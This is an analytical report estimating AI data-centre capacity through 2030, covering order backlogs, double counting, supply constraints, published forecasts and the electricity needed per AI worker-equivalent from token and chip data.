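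Siemens Energy has €164 billion of undelivered orders across all its businesses. Rhein-Zeitung's *4,1 Milliarden* puts that at almost four times the company's annual revenue. The total also includes turbines and long service contracts, so it can't be used as the waiting time for a transformer. GE Vernova expects investment in the factories it gained by acquiring the transformer maker Prolec to raise output materially in 2028. That would be too late for most buildings due to open in 2027.

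### Leases and contracted backlogs

A developer often builds and powers a data centre, then leases it to a cloud company or an AI laboratory, which may install the chips itself. A signed lease is good evidence of demand because the tenant agrees to pay rent for years. It is weaker evidence that the building will open on time, since rent normally starts only when the building is ready.

Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering data-centre capacity. The cut is 3% of Microsoft's spending for the year, and the company will probably include the money in a later forecast.

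Cloud companies also report a contracted backlog, which is work that customers have agreed to pay for but that the company has not yet recorded as revenue. Oracle calls its backlog "remaining performance obligations". To earn this money, Oracle must find or build the capacity, and its customers must be able to pay. When much of a backlog comes from one AI laboratory, payment depends largely on that laboratory's future income.

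Google Cloud's backlog was over $460 billion in April 2026, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza*. At $10–13 billion per gigawatt per year, that would pay for 35–46 GW for one year, or 7–9 GW for five years, the usual length of OpenAI's contracts. The true capacity is lower because the backlog includes ordinary cloud services and software.

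Total commitments are even harder to convert into gigawatts. 金融界's *五大科技巨头承诺未来数年数据中心等领域投入超3万亿美元* (2026), an AI-generated market summary, reports that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have together committed over $3 trillion to leases, buildings, energy and equipment. Its figure for Meta, over $800 billion, is at least plausible, since NDTV Profit gave almost $700 billion in July. The total includes decades of rent and electricity payments, so dividing it by the cost of building 1 GW, which gives about 100 GW, is not a reliable way to estimate capacity.

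### Counting the same gigawatt four times

At least four companies could include Related Digital's 461 MW building in Michigan in their own totals.

| Company | What it could report | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Related Digital, the developer | Building under construction | 0.46 GW |
| Oracle, the cloud company | Capacity leased for a customer | 0.46 GW |
| OpenAI, the laboratory | Computing capacity under contract | 0.46 GW |
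| The chip maker | Systems ordered for the site | 0.46 GW |
| Sum of the four totals | | 1.84 GW |

SB Energy's Ohio campus is a larger example of possible double counting. ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías* (2026) reports that OpenAI will lease the campus's nine buildings for 20 years and fill them almost entirely with Nvidia systems. All 4.25 GW could therefore appear in the plans of SB Energy, OpenAI and Nvidia. The same capacity may also be included in an earlier total, because NVIDIA (2025) announced a partnership to deploy at least 10 GW of its systems for OpenAI.

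Nvidia has also guaranteed OpenAI's rent in Ohio, up to a maximum of $105 billion. The guarantee for each building begins only when that building is finished, and Nvidia expects the first to begin in its fiscal 2029, which starts in February 2028. The guarantees reduce the risk that the landlord will not be paid, but give little protection against construction delays.

The same money can also be counted several times. OpenAI's payments appear in Oracle's backlog, and Oracle's spending on chips becomes Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia has itself committed $102 billion to cloud services and data-centre leases, partly for its own research.

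The simplest way to avoid double counting is to add up the buildings' capacity and use orders for chips and turbines only as evidence that the buildings will open. Even then, capacity that one company rents from another can be counted twice. Morgan Stanley expects Meta's own spending to add 3.5 GW in 2027, or about 4 GW including Meta's spending with other cloud companies. The extra 0.5 GW may already be in those companies' totals.

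### Which input will run short first?

Dylan Patel expects chips and memory to hold back AI more than electricity will. He argues in the interview that the United States will be able to increase its power supply, while memory faces a severe shortage. He expects the tightest limit by 2030 to be the supply of the Dutch company ASML's machines, which are needed to print the most advanced chips.

Relative costs support his view of power. Spread over 20 years, the $105 billion guarantee in Ohio comes to about $1.2 billion per gigawatt per year for the site and building. Renting computing capacity costs about ten times as much. A company could therefore pay far more for electricity and buildings without making AI much more expensive, and it loses a lot of revenue each month that its chips sit idle. Turbine buyers already behave this way. A Siemens Energy executive told S&P Global that speed was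 "currently more critical than efficiency" and that data-centre customers would pay extra for it.

Others see the grid as the main constraint. dpa-AFX reports that grids and power plants in parts of the United States are reaching their limits. Manufacturing capacity also limits the supply of turbines, however much buyers are willing to pay. Siemens Energy's chief executive said in June that the company had already done everything it could to raise output in the short term.

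Judging by turbine orders, most new American data centres will probably still need the grid. Siemens Energy puts the world turbine market at 100–120 GW a year and the American share at 40%, or 40–48 GW. If a quarter of that is for data centres, it comes to 10–12 GW a year, enough to power less than a third of the 38 GW of data centres that American developers started in the past twelve months. More sites could avoid the grid than this suggests, because the data-centre share may be higher in the United States than in Siemens Energy's worldwide orders, and developers can also use engines and fuel cells.

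Mitsubishi's chief executive expects the high cost of off-grid power to push data centres back to utilities (Penrod, 2026, *Off-grid costs will push data centers back to utilities*). This would make grid connections more important, but Mitsubishi sells large turbines to utilities, so it has reason to favour that outcome. Nvidia likewise benefits when investors believe that demand exceeds supply.

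The disagreement is partly about different years. Most of the buildings for 2027 are already under construction, and Nvidia expects supply to limit its growth, so a chip shortage is more likely than a power shortage that year. Power becomes a more serious risk from 2028, when new sites will depend on grid approvals and turbines that are already scarce. A local power shortage may be easier to avoid than a chip shortage, because a developer can move a project to another state or country. Switching from Nvidia to Google's or Amazon's chips helps less, since those chips need advanced memory from the same few manufacturers.

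## How much capacity do forecasts expect by 2030?

AI data centres will probably have about 180 GW of facility power worldwide by the end of 2030, roughly four times what is running now. A fall in investment could hold the total to about 110 GW, and continued fast construction could raise it to 260 GW. The main published forecasts imply between 130 and 160 GW. These look low because the industry is already adding capacity at about the rate they imply, and chip orders and construction starts suggest faster growth in 2027.

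### The main forecasts

The IEA forecasts that the world's 120 GW of data-centre capacity will double by 2030, according to Portfolio's *Nagy pofonba szaladhat bele az AI-szektor* (2026), a Hungarian news report. AI would account for about 90 GW of the new capacity. The forecast comes from the IEA's Stated Policies Scenario, which follows the policies that governments have adopted or announced.

McKinsey's *The cost of compute* (April 2025) forecasts demand for 156 GW of AI capacity in 2030, including 125 GW added from the start of 2025. Its slower scenario adds 78 GW over the same period, and its faster one adds 205 GW. McKinsey's *Data center demands* forecasts 219 GW for data centres of all types. Structure Research expects 150 GW for AI.

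Three other forecasts cover only the United States. *Powering Intelligence*, by Blanford, Wilson and colleagues, presents scenarios from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the electricity industry. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL) published its forecast in December 2024, and Mytton considers it the best technical baseline for American demand. RTO Insider's *EPRI, Epoch AI Estimate Power Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a joint forecast by EPRI and Epoch AI.

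| Forecast | Published | Region | Covers | Capacity in 2030 | Type of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | November 2026 | World | All data centres | 240 GW | Unclear |
| McKinsey | April 2025 | World | All data centres | 219 GW | Unclear |
| McKinsey | April 2025 | World | AI | 156 GW | Unclear |
| Structure Research | July 2026 | World | AI | 150 GW | Unclear |
| EPRI | February 2026 | US | All data centres and cryptocurrency mines | 56–132 GW | IT power |
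| LBNL | December 2024 | US | All data centres | 37–66 GW (in 2028) | Average use |
| Epoch AI and EPRI | 2025 | US | AI | Over 50 GW | Unclear |

The table converts LBNL's forecast of 325–580 TWh a year to average power by dividing it by the hours in a year. The result is much lower than EPRI's range, partly because average use is always below capacity. EPRI's own scenarios also look smaller as averages. A slide from EPRI (2026) gives 45 GW for the low scenario and 94 GW for the high one. These figures almost certainly describe average use, because they are close to the average draw implied by the 380–790 TWh that Blanford and colleagues forecast. At a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, the 56–132 GW of IT power would need 67–185 GW of facility power. The high scenario could therefore appear as 94, 132 or 185 GW.

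"By 2030" is also ambiguous, since it can mean the start or the end of the year. When the industry is adding 30 GW or more a year, that one-year difference alone can explain much of the gap between two forecasts.

### Adding up projects

EPRI counts the data centres that are already running, plus the share of projects at each stage of development that it assumes will be operating by 2030. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) lists these shares.

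| Scenario | Under construction | Advanced planning | Early planning | Data centres' share of US electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Most | 25% | None | 9% |
| Medium | All | 75% | 10% | 13% |
| High | All | All | 30% | 17% |

This method can show where new demand will appear, which helps grid planners. But it includes the duplicates and speculative projects on developers' lists, and Mytton treats the result as a noisy signal of demand. Project lists also become less useful for later years. EPRI limits its scenarios to 2030 because developers have not yet announced most of the projects that will determine capacity after that.

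The low scenario would need 67–78 GW of facility power in 2030, and developers have nearly built that much already. Cleanview counted 65 GW operating in November 2026, with another 58 GW under construction. Cleanview and EPRI may define capacity differently, but only a large difference would make the low scenario plausible again. The high scenario would need 35–62 GW more than everything now operating or under construction. At the current rate of construction starts, developers would begin building that much within one to two years.

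### Multiplying equipment shipments

LBNL and the IEA work much as Epoch AI does when it counts chips, but they start from sales of servers and estimate average power rather than the maximum. In simplified form, the calculation is:

average power = servers in use × average power per server × PUE

Analysts estimate the number of servers in use by adding up several years of shipments and subtracting retired machines. If 2 million AI servers each drew 10 kilowatts on average and the PUE was 1.2, their data centres would draw 24 GW. Analysts then repeat the calculation with the shipments they expect in later years.

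The main advantage of forecasting from server shipments is that phantom projects don't directly affect the result, since a data centre can't use servers that nobody has made. The main weakness is that small errors in the assumptions multiply. If servers drew 20% less power than assumed and owners retired them a year earlier, the total could fall by much more than 20%. Shipments also show little about whether local grids can power the servers.

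The capacity implied by the IEA's electricity forecast depends heavily on the load factor. According to Asianet Newsable, the agency expects AI-optimised facilities to account for about 75% of the growth in data centres' electricity use by 2030. With total use rising from 485 TWh in 2025 to 1,000 TWh in 2030, that share is 386 TWh a year, or an average draw of 44 GW. At a load factor of 60–80%, AI sites would need only 55–74 GW of new capacity to use that much, yet the agency expects them to add about 90 GW from late 2026 alone.

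Part of the difference arises because a data centre that opens in November 2030 counts in full towards year-end capacity but uses little electricity that year. The IEA may also expect many sites to run well below their maximum power. Either way, its capacity forecast is a better guide to what companies will build than a figure worked out from its electricity forecast.

McKinsey's sources include Nvidia's financial reports and sales forecasts from market research firms, so its model probably most resembles this method. Structure Research's company-by-company total is closer to a project count.

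### Extending a growth curve

The simplest method takes recent growth and continues it:

future capacity = present capacity × (1 + annual growth rate)^years

Epoch AI and EPRI estimated in 2025 that AI in the United States needed 5 GW and could need more than 50 GW by 2030. Their four scenarios allowed for sharp but limited growth. A tenfold increase over five years is 58% a year, which would have brought the 5 GW to about 9 GW by November 2026. If half of the world's 44 GW of AI capacity is in the United States, US capacity is about 22 GW, more than twice that.

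Some of that gap probably comes from a low starting point. By the estimates above, the United States already had 9–12 GW of AI capacity at the end of 2025 if its share was half. Growth has also been faster than 58%. American AI capacity would now need to grow only about 22% a year from 22 GW to reach 50 GW by the end of 2030.

The method is even more sensitive to the growth rate. Four years of growth from 44 GW worldwide would give 126 GW at 30% a year and 223 GW at 50%. If capacity kept doubling every year, as it roughly has recently, it would reach about 700 GW.

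That last figure is far out of reach. Companies would have to add about 350 GW in 2030 alone. *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, the IEA's spring report (Spencer and Singh, 2026), puts the cost of advanced AI data centres at $40–50 billion per gigawatt, including computers. The capacity added in 2030 would therefore cost $14–18 trillion. A growth curve fits well until money, chips or power run short, and its formula doesn't show when that will happen.

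### Why the main forecasts look low

The IEA forecasts 90 GW of new AI capacity over the four years to the end of 2030, or about 22 GW a year. AI capacity grew by an estimated 20–26 GW in the first eleven months of 2026, so the forecast implies almost no acceleration. If the industry adds 30–50 GW in 2027, as chip supply and construction suggest, it would have to slow to 13–20 GW a year from 2028 to 2030 to match the forecast.

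McKinsey forecast 156 GW of AI capacity by 2030, but it started from about 31 GW at the beginning of 2025, when probably only 9–12 GW was running. Adding its forecast growth of 125 GW to the lower base gives about 135 GW, almost the same as adding the IEA's 90 GW to today's 44 GW. McKinsey expected capacity to grow by 13 GW in 2025, with the annual increase rising to 31 GW by 2030. Growth in 2025 was a little slower, at about 9–12 GW, but the industry will probably reach or pass 31 GW a year in 2027, three years earlier than McKinsey forecast.

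Spending forecasts are consistent with this. The IEA expects about $4 trillion of investment in data centres by 2030, including power equipment. TrendForce forecasts that nine large cloud companies will spend $957 billion in 2026, and four years at that rate would come to $3.8 trillion. Some of that money will go to things other than data centres, but the nine companies are also only part of the market.

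Forecasters have been raising their forecasts. EPRI's scenarios are about 60% higher than those it published in 2024, mainly because developers announced and started many projects in the following 18 months. The IEA raised its forecast by less, from 950 TWh in its spring report to 1,000 TWh in November.

The agency has reasons for caution. Spencer and Singh expect the shortage of advanced memory to last until at least the end of 2027. They also warn that data centres now cost too much for technology companies to fund from their own cash. In 2026, the largest cloud companies will put almost all the cash their operations generate into capital spending, and technology companies issued about $200 billion of debt in 2025. Construction after 2027 will therefore depend partly on whether investors still expect AI to make money. Spencer and Singh think growth could more easily exceed expectations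 after 2030, once suppliers have built more factories.

Mytton also doubts the highest American scenarios because companies have a strong incentive to make computing more efficient. That is a better reason to expect lower electricity use per task than to expect lower capacity. He notes that cheaper AI may increase total use, and a company that has paid for a building and its power connection will usually fill it with whatever chips are available.

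### What a "power gap" measures

Some analysts forecast a shortage of electricity for data centres, often called a power gap. S&P Global, for example, has set 44 GW needed by 2028 against 25 GW available. The calculation is a subtraction:

power gap = power that data centres are likely to want − power that suppliers are likely to have available

The 19 GW gap depends on two separate forecasts. If demand were 20% lower than forecast and supply 20% higher, the gap would shrink to about 5 GW. The gap also can't last as calculated, because a data centre can't run without power. Developers delay the project, move it, or find electricity elsewhere.

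On-site generation could fill part of the gap. Spencer and Singh estimate that 15–27 GW of on-site gas generation may power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. They calculate that a reliable site needs 30–70% more generating capacity than its demand, so closing a 19 GW gap with on-site gas alone would take 25–32 GW of equipment. Portfolio reports that by August 2026 developers had planned about 180 GW of gas generation for American data centres. Construction has not started on most of it. When the IEA checked satellite images for its spring report, only about a fifth of such projects had begun clearing land or building.

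Batteries and flexible operation can help too. A grid that is short of power for only a few hundred hours a year may be able to connect a data centre that agrees to cut its use during those hours. Spencer and Singh expect data centres to have 20–25 GW of batteries by 2030.

Subtracting a power gap from a forecast like the IEA's would count the same obstacles twice, because the agency has already lowered its outlook to allow for slow grid connections and scarce equipment.

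Power gaps are also a poor guide to whether there would be enough capacity for transformative AI, because they measure supply against ordinary expected growth in demand, as companies adopt AI gradually and developers respond. If AI took over a tenth of the world's paid work within five years, demand could be much higher than forecast. Whether there would be enough power for that depends on how much electricity AI needs to do a person's work, so closing a 19 GW gap might be insufficient or unnecessary.

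### Low, middle and high figures for AI in 2030

The three figures below are for worldwide facility power at the end of 2030, and all start from the 44 GW now running. The costs are based on Spencer and Singh's figure of $40–50 billion per gigawatt.

| Case | AI facility power | Average added per year | Annual growth | Average cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 110 GW | 16–17 GW | 26% | $0.7–0.8 trillion |
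| Middle | 180 GW | 34 GW | 42% | $1.4–1.7 trillion |
| High | 260 GW | 54 GW | 56% | $2.2–2.7 trillion |

In the low case, American developers finish nearly all of the 58 GW now under construction but start few other projects, because investors lose confidence or states block new sites. If three-quarters of the finished capacity is used for AI, American AI capacity grows by about 41 GW. Other countries add another 25 GW, about two years of growth at their likely 2026 pace. The resulting total capacity is close to the 109 GW in McKinsey's slow scenario, although McKinsey started from a higher base.

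The middle case assumes the industry adds about 34 GW a year through 2030. That is in the lower part of the 30–50 GW range for 2027, so yearly additions would rise once more and then level off. New memory and turbine factories would allow further growth, while grid delays, state pauses and borrowing costs would limit it. The main reason to doubt the 34 GW figure is that companies would have to spend considerably more each year than the nine largest cloud companies will spend in 2026.

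Reaching the high case of 260 GW would require only slightly faster construction than in the past year, when developers in the United States started building 38 GW. If they kept up that pace through 2028 and finished everything by the end of 2030, they would open about 134 GW, including the 58 GW already under construction. If three-quarters of that were for AI and the rest of the world added an equal amount of AI capacity, the global total for AI would reach about 245 GW. The high case would also require manufacturers to supply enough chips to fill the buildings.

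The IEA's forecast falls between the low and middle cases, at about 134 GW if its figures are for facility power. If they are for IT power, the 90 GW of new capacity would need 108–126 GW of facility power, for a total of 152–170 GW. Today's AI capacity could be anywhere from 26 to 68 GW, so correcting that starting estimate alone could lower all three cases by up to 18 GW or raise them by up to 24 GW.

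## How much power does a given amount of AI work take?

AI needs an average of about 100 watts to match one worker's output on tasks it can already do, or 0.1 GW for a million workers. Reasonable estimates for a million workers run from 0.02 to 0.6 GW. The range is wide because AI companies do not publish how much electricity their models use per token, and because the number of tokens in a day's work varies greatly between jobs. By 2030, better chips and software could cut the figure to less than a tenth, or harder tasks could raise it tenfold.

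### From the price of tokens to electricity

One way to estimate the electricity behind AI work is to start with what customers pay and work out how much of the money goes on power:

electricity per workday = tokens per workday × price per token × running costs as a share of the price × electricity as a share of running costs ÷ price of electricity

Suppose a day's work takes 12 million tokens at an average price of $1.40 per million. Running costs are 60% of the price, electricity is 12% of running costs, and a kilowatt-hour (kWh) costs $0.06.

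1. The customer pays $16.80 for the tokens.
2. The AI company spends $10.08 of that on running the model.
3. Of the running costs, $1.21 goes on electricity.
4. At $0.06 per kWh, $1.21 buys about 20 kWh.

Over 250 workdays, one worker-equivalent would use about 5,000 kWh, or 575 watts averaged over the whole year. A million worker-equivalents would draw an average of 0.58 GW, and a billion would use 5,000 TWh a year.

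The token price is only slightly high. Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026), in *AI Value Capture*, estimate that agents running on Anthropic's Opus 4.7 cost an average of $0.99 per million tokens in May 2026. The list price was $5 per million for input and $25 for output. The average was much lower because their agents read about 300 tokens for every one they wrote, and over 90% of the input came from a cache, for which Anthropic charges $0.50 per million.

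The assumption about running costs is out of date. According to Nishball and colleagues, Anthropic's gross margin on inference rose from 38% to over 70% in the first months of 2026, so running costs fell from about 62% of revenue to under 30%. A more speculative forum post, *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*, estimates that serving an Opus model costs $0.16–0.21 per million tokens and that the price is $1.20–1.90, which would make running costs 11–13% of the price.

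The 12% for electricity is too high for a different reason. It fits a 1 GW site that pays $1.3 billion a year for power, which is about $0.15 per kWh even if the site runs at full load all year, but the last step of the calculation assumes $0.06. At that price and a load factor of 70%, electricity for 1 GW would cost about $0.37 billion a year, or 3–4% of the $10–13 billion cost of renting the computing capacity.

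If tokens sell for $0.99 per million, running costs are 30% of that price and electricity is 3–4% of running costs, a 12-million-token workday takes about 2 kWh. A million worker-equivalents would then draw 0.05–0.06 GW, a tenth of the first result.

We can test both versions against Anthropic's revenue. The original assumptions imply that AI companies use 1.2 kWh for every dollar their customers spend. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $44 billion in May 2026, so its inference alone would have drawn 6 GW on average. That is at least as much power as forecasters expect the company to have for all purposes at the end of the year. The corrected assumptions imply 0.7–0.9 GW, which is plausible.

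Whether there would be enough electricity in 2030 depends on the assumptions used. If the world's electricity production grew by 1,000 TWh a year for four years and the whole increase went to AI, AI would have 4,000 TWh more. On the original assumptions, doing half of the world's work at 15 million tokens a day would take 11,000 TWh. At 10 million tokens a day it would take over 7,000 TWh, and use would have to fall to about 5 million to fit within the 4,000 TWh. On the corrected assumptions, even 15 million tokens a day would take only 900–1,200 TWh.

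### From chips to digital workers

The second route starts with computing capacity. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI was using about 480,000 H100-equivalents for inference, or 44% of its total, and that they could do the work of 7 million people on tasks AI could already do. The calculation first estimates how many tokens OpenAI's GPT-5 model generated each day, in two ways:

- In practice the chips could perform about 10²⁵ calculations a day, and GPT-5 probably needed 100–600 billion for each token. That gives 10–100 trillion tokens.
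- ChatGPT probably sent about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for other companies' software, that gives 20 trillion tokens.

Combining the two gave a median of 19 trillion tokens. It is harder to estimate how many tokens equal a day of human work. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens over eight hours. If one GPT-5 token were worth one token of human thought, 19 trillion tokens would equal a day's work by about 80 million people.

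Epoch AI also used results from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks that AI can complete. GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for software tasks that take a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day would take 0.8 million to 8 million tokens, so OpenAI could match between 2.4 million and 24 million people. Combining both approaches gave the median of 7 million people, with a 90% confidence interval of 400,000 to around 300 million.

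At about 1.75 kW of facility power per H100, 480,000 H100s would need 840 MW. That is 120 watts for each of the 7 million workers, or 0.12 GW per million. The confidence interval for the number of workers gives a range of 0.003 to 2.1 GW per million.

This figure is probably high for an average draw, because the 840 MW is a maximum. The estimate also includes a full share of the chips for each digital worker every day of the year, whereas a person works about 250 days. Adjusting for a 70% load factor and the extra days would lower the result to about 0.06 GW per million. These corrections are small compared with the confidence interval, so 0.12 GW remains a reasonable, slightly cautious figure.

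### How many tokens make a workday?

The price calculation uses 12 million tokens a day, over four times the 2.7 million that Epoch AI's median implies. Epoch AI's calculation mainly covers tokens that the model writes, while most of the 12 million are tokens that an agent reads, often many times over.

Newer evidence comes from companies' spending. *TokenBudgeting* (Huang, Brookhart and Patel, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure of $150–250 a month for the average developer using its coding agent, Claude Code. At $0.99 per million tokens, that is 7–12 million tokens per workday. But these developers are still working themselves, so the tokens add to what each would have produced alone. The added output may be a fraction of one person's, or perhaps more than one person's.

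Comparing the tasks AI completes with the time a person would need for them avoids that problem. Examples that Nishball and colleagues give from their own company roughly suggest that AI can do eight hours of analysts' work for $7–30 in tokens. *Compute as People*, a blog post that converts computing capacity into an equivalent number of workers, cites tests in which AI agents used about 29 million input tokens and 0.5 million output tokens per eight-hour run on research problems.

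| Evidence | Tokens per workday |
|---|---|
| Speed of human thought | 0.24 million |
| GPT-5 on METR's software tasks | 0.8–8 million |
| Average developer's spending on Claude Code | 7–12 million |
| Analysts' tasks at SemiAnalysis | 7–30 million |
| Eight-hour runs by research agents | about 29 million |
| Average use per employee at SemiAnalysis | about 240 million |

The last row is too high to use as an estimate for one person's work. SemiAnalysis has a few employees who run many agents at once, and it says that AI now does tasks its staff could not have done before. Most of the other evidence comes from software, research and financial analysis, where a computer can often check the result. Work that depends on judgement or on knowing an organisation well could take many more tokens, especially if the AI has to try several times before someone accepts the result.

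An estimate of tokens per worker from early 2026 may include a lot of waste. Early that year, an employee at Meta built a dashboard that ranked the company's heaviest token users, and according to Huang and colleagues, people had agents do research for hours just to raise their rank. Meta's staff used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. Many companies have since set budgets, ranging from $250 to tens of thousands of dollars a month per employee. Uber capped spending at $1,500 after using up its annual budget for coding agents in four months.

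### Why cached tokens change the answer

At each step of a task, the model behind an agent needs everything that has happened so far, including the files it has opened and any error messages. A cache keeps the results of processing the earlier text, so the model only has to process the new part in full. Reading from the cache takes much less energy than processing the earlier text again.

The energy used per input, output or cached token is uncertain. Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, made an estimate that he describes as "napkin math". He started from Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, used 40 Wh to answer a question with 100,000 tokens of input. He divided that energy between input and output in the same ratio as Anthropic's prices, and assumed that a cached token takes a tenth of the energy of a new one because it costs a tenth as much.

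*The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) reports typical figures for GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. The median request had 68,000 tokens of context, 63,000 of them cached, and the model wrote 247 tokens in response. The following breakdown applies Couch's estimates to that request.

| Type of token | Tokens | Wh per million | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 63,000 | 39 | 2.5 Wh |
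| New input | 5,000 | 390 | 2.0 Wh |
| Output | 247 | 1,950 | 0.5 Wh |
| Total | 68,247 | 72 on average | 4.9 Wh |

If every token took as much energy as an output token, the same request would use 133 Wh, 27 times as much. The original price calculation is wrong in nearly the same way, because it implies 1.7 kWh per million tokens, close to Couch's figure for output tokens, even though these make up well under 1% of the tokens in agents' work.

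An estimate based on a heavy user's records is consistent with the lower figure. In Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather reports that his coding agents processed 3.2 billion tokens in eight weeks. His 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 calls to the model, and 96% of the tokens were cache reads. He estimates that this work used 170 kWh (range 70–330 kWh), or about 0.05 kWh per million tokens. The low estimate assumes that a cached token takes 1% of the energy of a new one, and the high estimate assumes 25%.

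*AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) uses values about five times as high as Couch's. It starts from an estimate that GPT-5, when reasoning at length, uses 33.8 Wh to produce a 1,500-token answer to a 10,000-token prompt. With those values, the Copilot request would take 23 Wh, or 0.33 kWh per million tokens.

If each worker-equivalent uses 12 million tokens a workday, and a million tokens take 0.05–0.33 kWh, a million worker-equivalents need 0.02–0.11 GW. The lower end may leave out some of the electricity a real service needs. Most of the 134 published estimates in the *TokWatt* database do not count machines kept idle in case demand rises (Bahi, 2026). In Google's measurements, idle machines accounted for 10% of the energy per prompt.

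Bahi also puts a developer's full day of work with coding agents at 2,150 Wh (range 1,200–5,900 Wh). If that day's work equals one person's output, a million worker-equivalents would draw 0.06 GW (0.03–0.17 GW). The figure comes from the same two people's logs, Couch's and Hausfather's, so it is not independent evidence. The energy per token is an estimate in both.

### When token counts mislead

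The same number of tokens can take very different amounts of electricity. A data centre saves energy by processing many users' requests together (batching). *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) measured the power use of a server with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. When a single agent worked through its steps one at a time, the server used 63 times as much energy per output token as when it was full of requests. The agent had a long context to read, and the chips were idle while it ran its tools.

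A busy commercial service would fill most of that idle time with other customers' requests, so the factor of 63 is an extreme case. But these estimates could be many times too low for a company that runs agents on its own lightly used servers. In the same experiments, asking a model to think for longer produced 21–75% more tokens but hardly changed the energy per token, so in that case the token count was a good predictor of energy use.

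*Long Live the Librarian!* (2026) compared three systems for fixing software. HyperAgent processed the fewest tokens but used the most energy. It must have used more energy per token than the others, perhaps because a smaller share of its tokens came from the cache. A company that reduces its token count by splitting work among several agents may therefore use more electricity.

Two other estimates avoid counting cached tokens but have other problems. *Compute as People* calculates that an hour of expert work takes about half an hour on one H100. At 2,000 working hours a year, the work of a million experts would take 0.2 GW. The calculation treats the full price of the tokens as the cost of computing, which raises the result, but it also assumes that an hour of an H100 costs about $12, roughly five times what the rental prices above imply, which lowers it.

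*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, a March 2026 blog post, estimates that an AI employee writing 100 tokens a second for 40 hours a week needs 650 watts. The estimate leaves out the power used to process input. More importantly, it assumes that each employee's computing capacity is reserved all week. If other agents used the same chips during the remaining 128 hours, the figure would fall to about 155 watts.

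| Method | Average power per million worker-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Price of tokens, original assumptions | 0.58 GW |
| Price of tokens, corrected costs | 0.05–0.06 GW |
| OpenAI's chips in 2025 | 0.12 GW (0.003–2.1 GW) |
| Energy per token, 12 million tokens a day | 0.02–0.11 GW |
| Developers' use of coding agents | 0.06 GW (0.03–0.17 GW) |
| H100 time per hour of expert work | 0.2 GW |
| AI employee, chips shared all week | 0.15 GW |

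The central estimates all lie between 0.02 and 0.2 GW, except for the one in the first row. They share some sources and assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. 0.58 GW is too high for today's office and software work, but it is useful as a high case. If harder work took 100 million tokens a day at 0.2 kWh per million, the result would be almost the same.

### Older methods based on brains and training runs

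Before there were good records of what AI agents use, researchers often compared computers with the human brain. One common estimate is that the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ calculations a second. Epoch AI finds that, at that rate, OpenAI's inference chips in 2025 could have matched only about 100,000 people. Matching each person would have taken around 8 kW, or 8 GW per million people, which is about 70 times Epoch AI's own estimate.

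The comparison relies on an uncertain estimate of the brain's computing power. Other estimates differ by a factor of ten or more, and the electrical power needed changes in proportion. The method also assumes that a computer must do as much computation as a brain to do a person's job. An AI can translate a document with far less, but may fail at an easy physical task however much computation it uses.

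Another method is to estimate how many copies of a model a developer could run on the chips that trained it. GPT-4's training took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ calculations. A cluster that could do that in 100 days could generate about 7 million tokens a second with the finished model, if each token took 350 billion calculations. That would match the output of about 520,000 people if a person produces 13 tokens a second, counting thought as well as writing, or 5.9 million people if a person produces 1.2 tokens a second, roughly typing speed.

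This is useful for estimating how many AI workers one company might have on the day it finishes training a powerful model. It is less useful for estimating the power a worldwide deployment would need, because other companies' chips could also run the model. The result also depends on the same unknown, how many AI tokens equal a person's work.

### How fast efficiency is improving

New chips do more calculations for the same electricity. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) cites a historical improvement of about 1.3 times a year. Skeptical Science cites a doubling every two years, or 1.4 times a year. Over four years, the slower rate would cut the power needed for a fixed amount of computing to 35% of today's level, and the faster rate would cut it to 25%.

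Some comparisons show much larger gains because they include the switch to number formats that use fewer bits. Nvidia's data-centre chips do about 150 times as many calculations per unit of energy as in 2016, but much of that gain comes from this switch. Developers can't keep halving the number of bits, because a model eventually starts to make mistakes.

Software can make the same chip far more productive. Nishball and colleagues report tests with DeepSeek R1, an open model, on Nvidia's B300 chip. Each chip produced about 1,000 tokens a second without any of three recent software techniques, about 8,000 with two of them, and 14,000 with all three.

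They also found that the best setup with a newer Nvidia system, the GB300, produced 17 times as many tokens per chip as the best setup with H100s. With a simpler number format that the H100 does not support, it produced 32 times as many. Each of the newer chips can draw 1,400 watts, twice as much as an H100, so the GB300 produced about 8.5 and 16 times as many tokens per watt of chip power, respectively.

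Not all of these gains will lower the estimates above, because the largest AI companies probably already use most of the software techniques, and companies were already installing GB300s in large numbers by 2026. Gains also spread slowly through the whole fleet, because companies usually keep running a chip for years after buying it. Nishball and colleagues expect Nvidia's next generation of systems, Vera Rubin, to deliver more than twice the performance per watt of the GB300.

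Models are also becoming more energy-efficient. Bahi reports Google's claim that the energy used by its median text prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. Better models, software and hardware all contributed to that drop. The figure also describes a short exchange with a chatbot, so it may be a poor guide to the energy used by an agent that works for hours on a difficult problem.

### Is a completed task still getting cheaper?

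According to *Compute as People*, the price of GPT-4-level models fell from about $40 to $0.10 per million tokens in less than two years. If that had continued, the electricity needed to do a person's work would soon be negligible. But customers usually switch to a better model when one appears, and it may cost more per token or generate more tokens.

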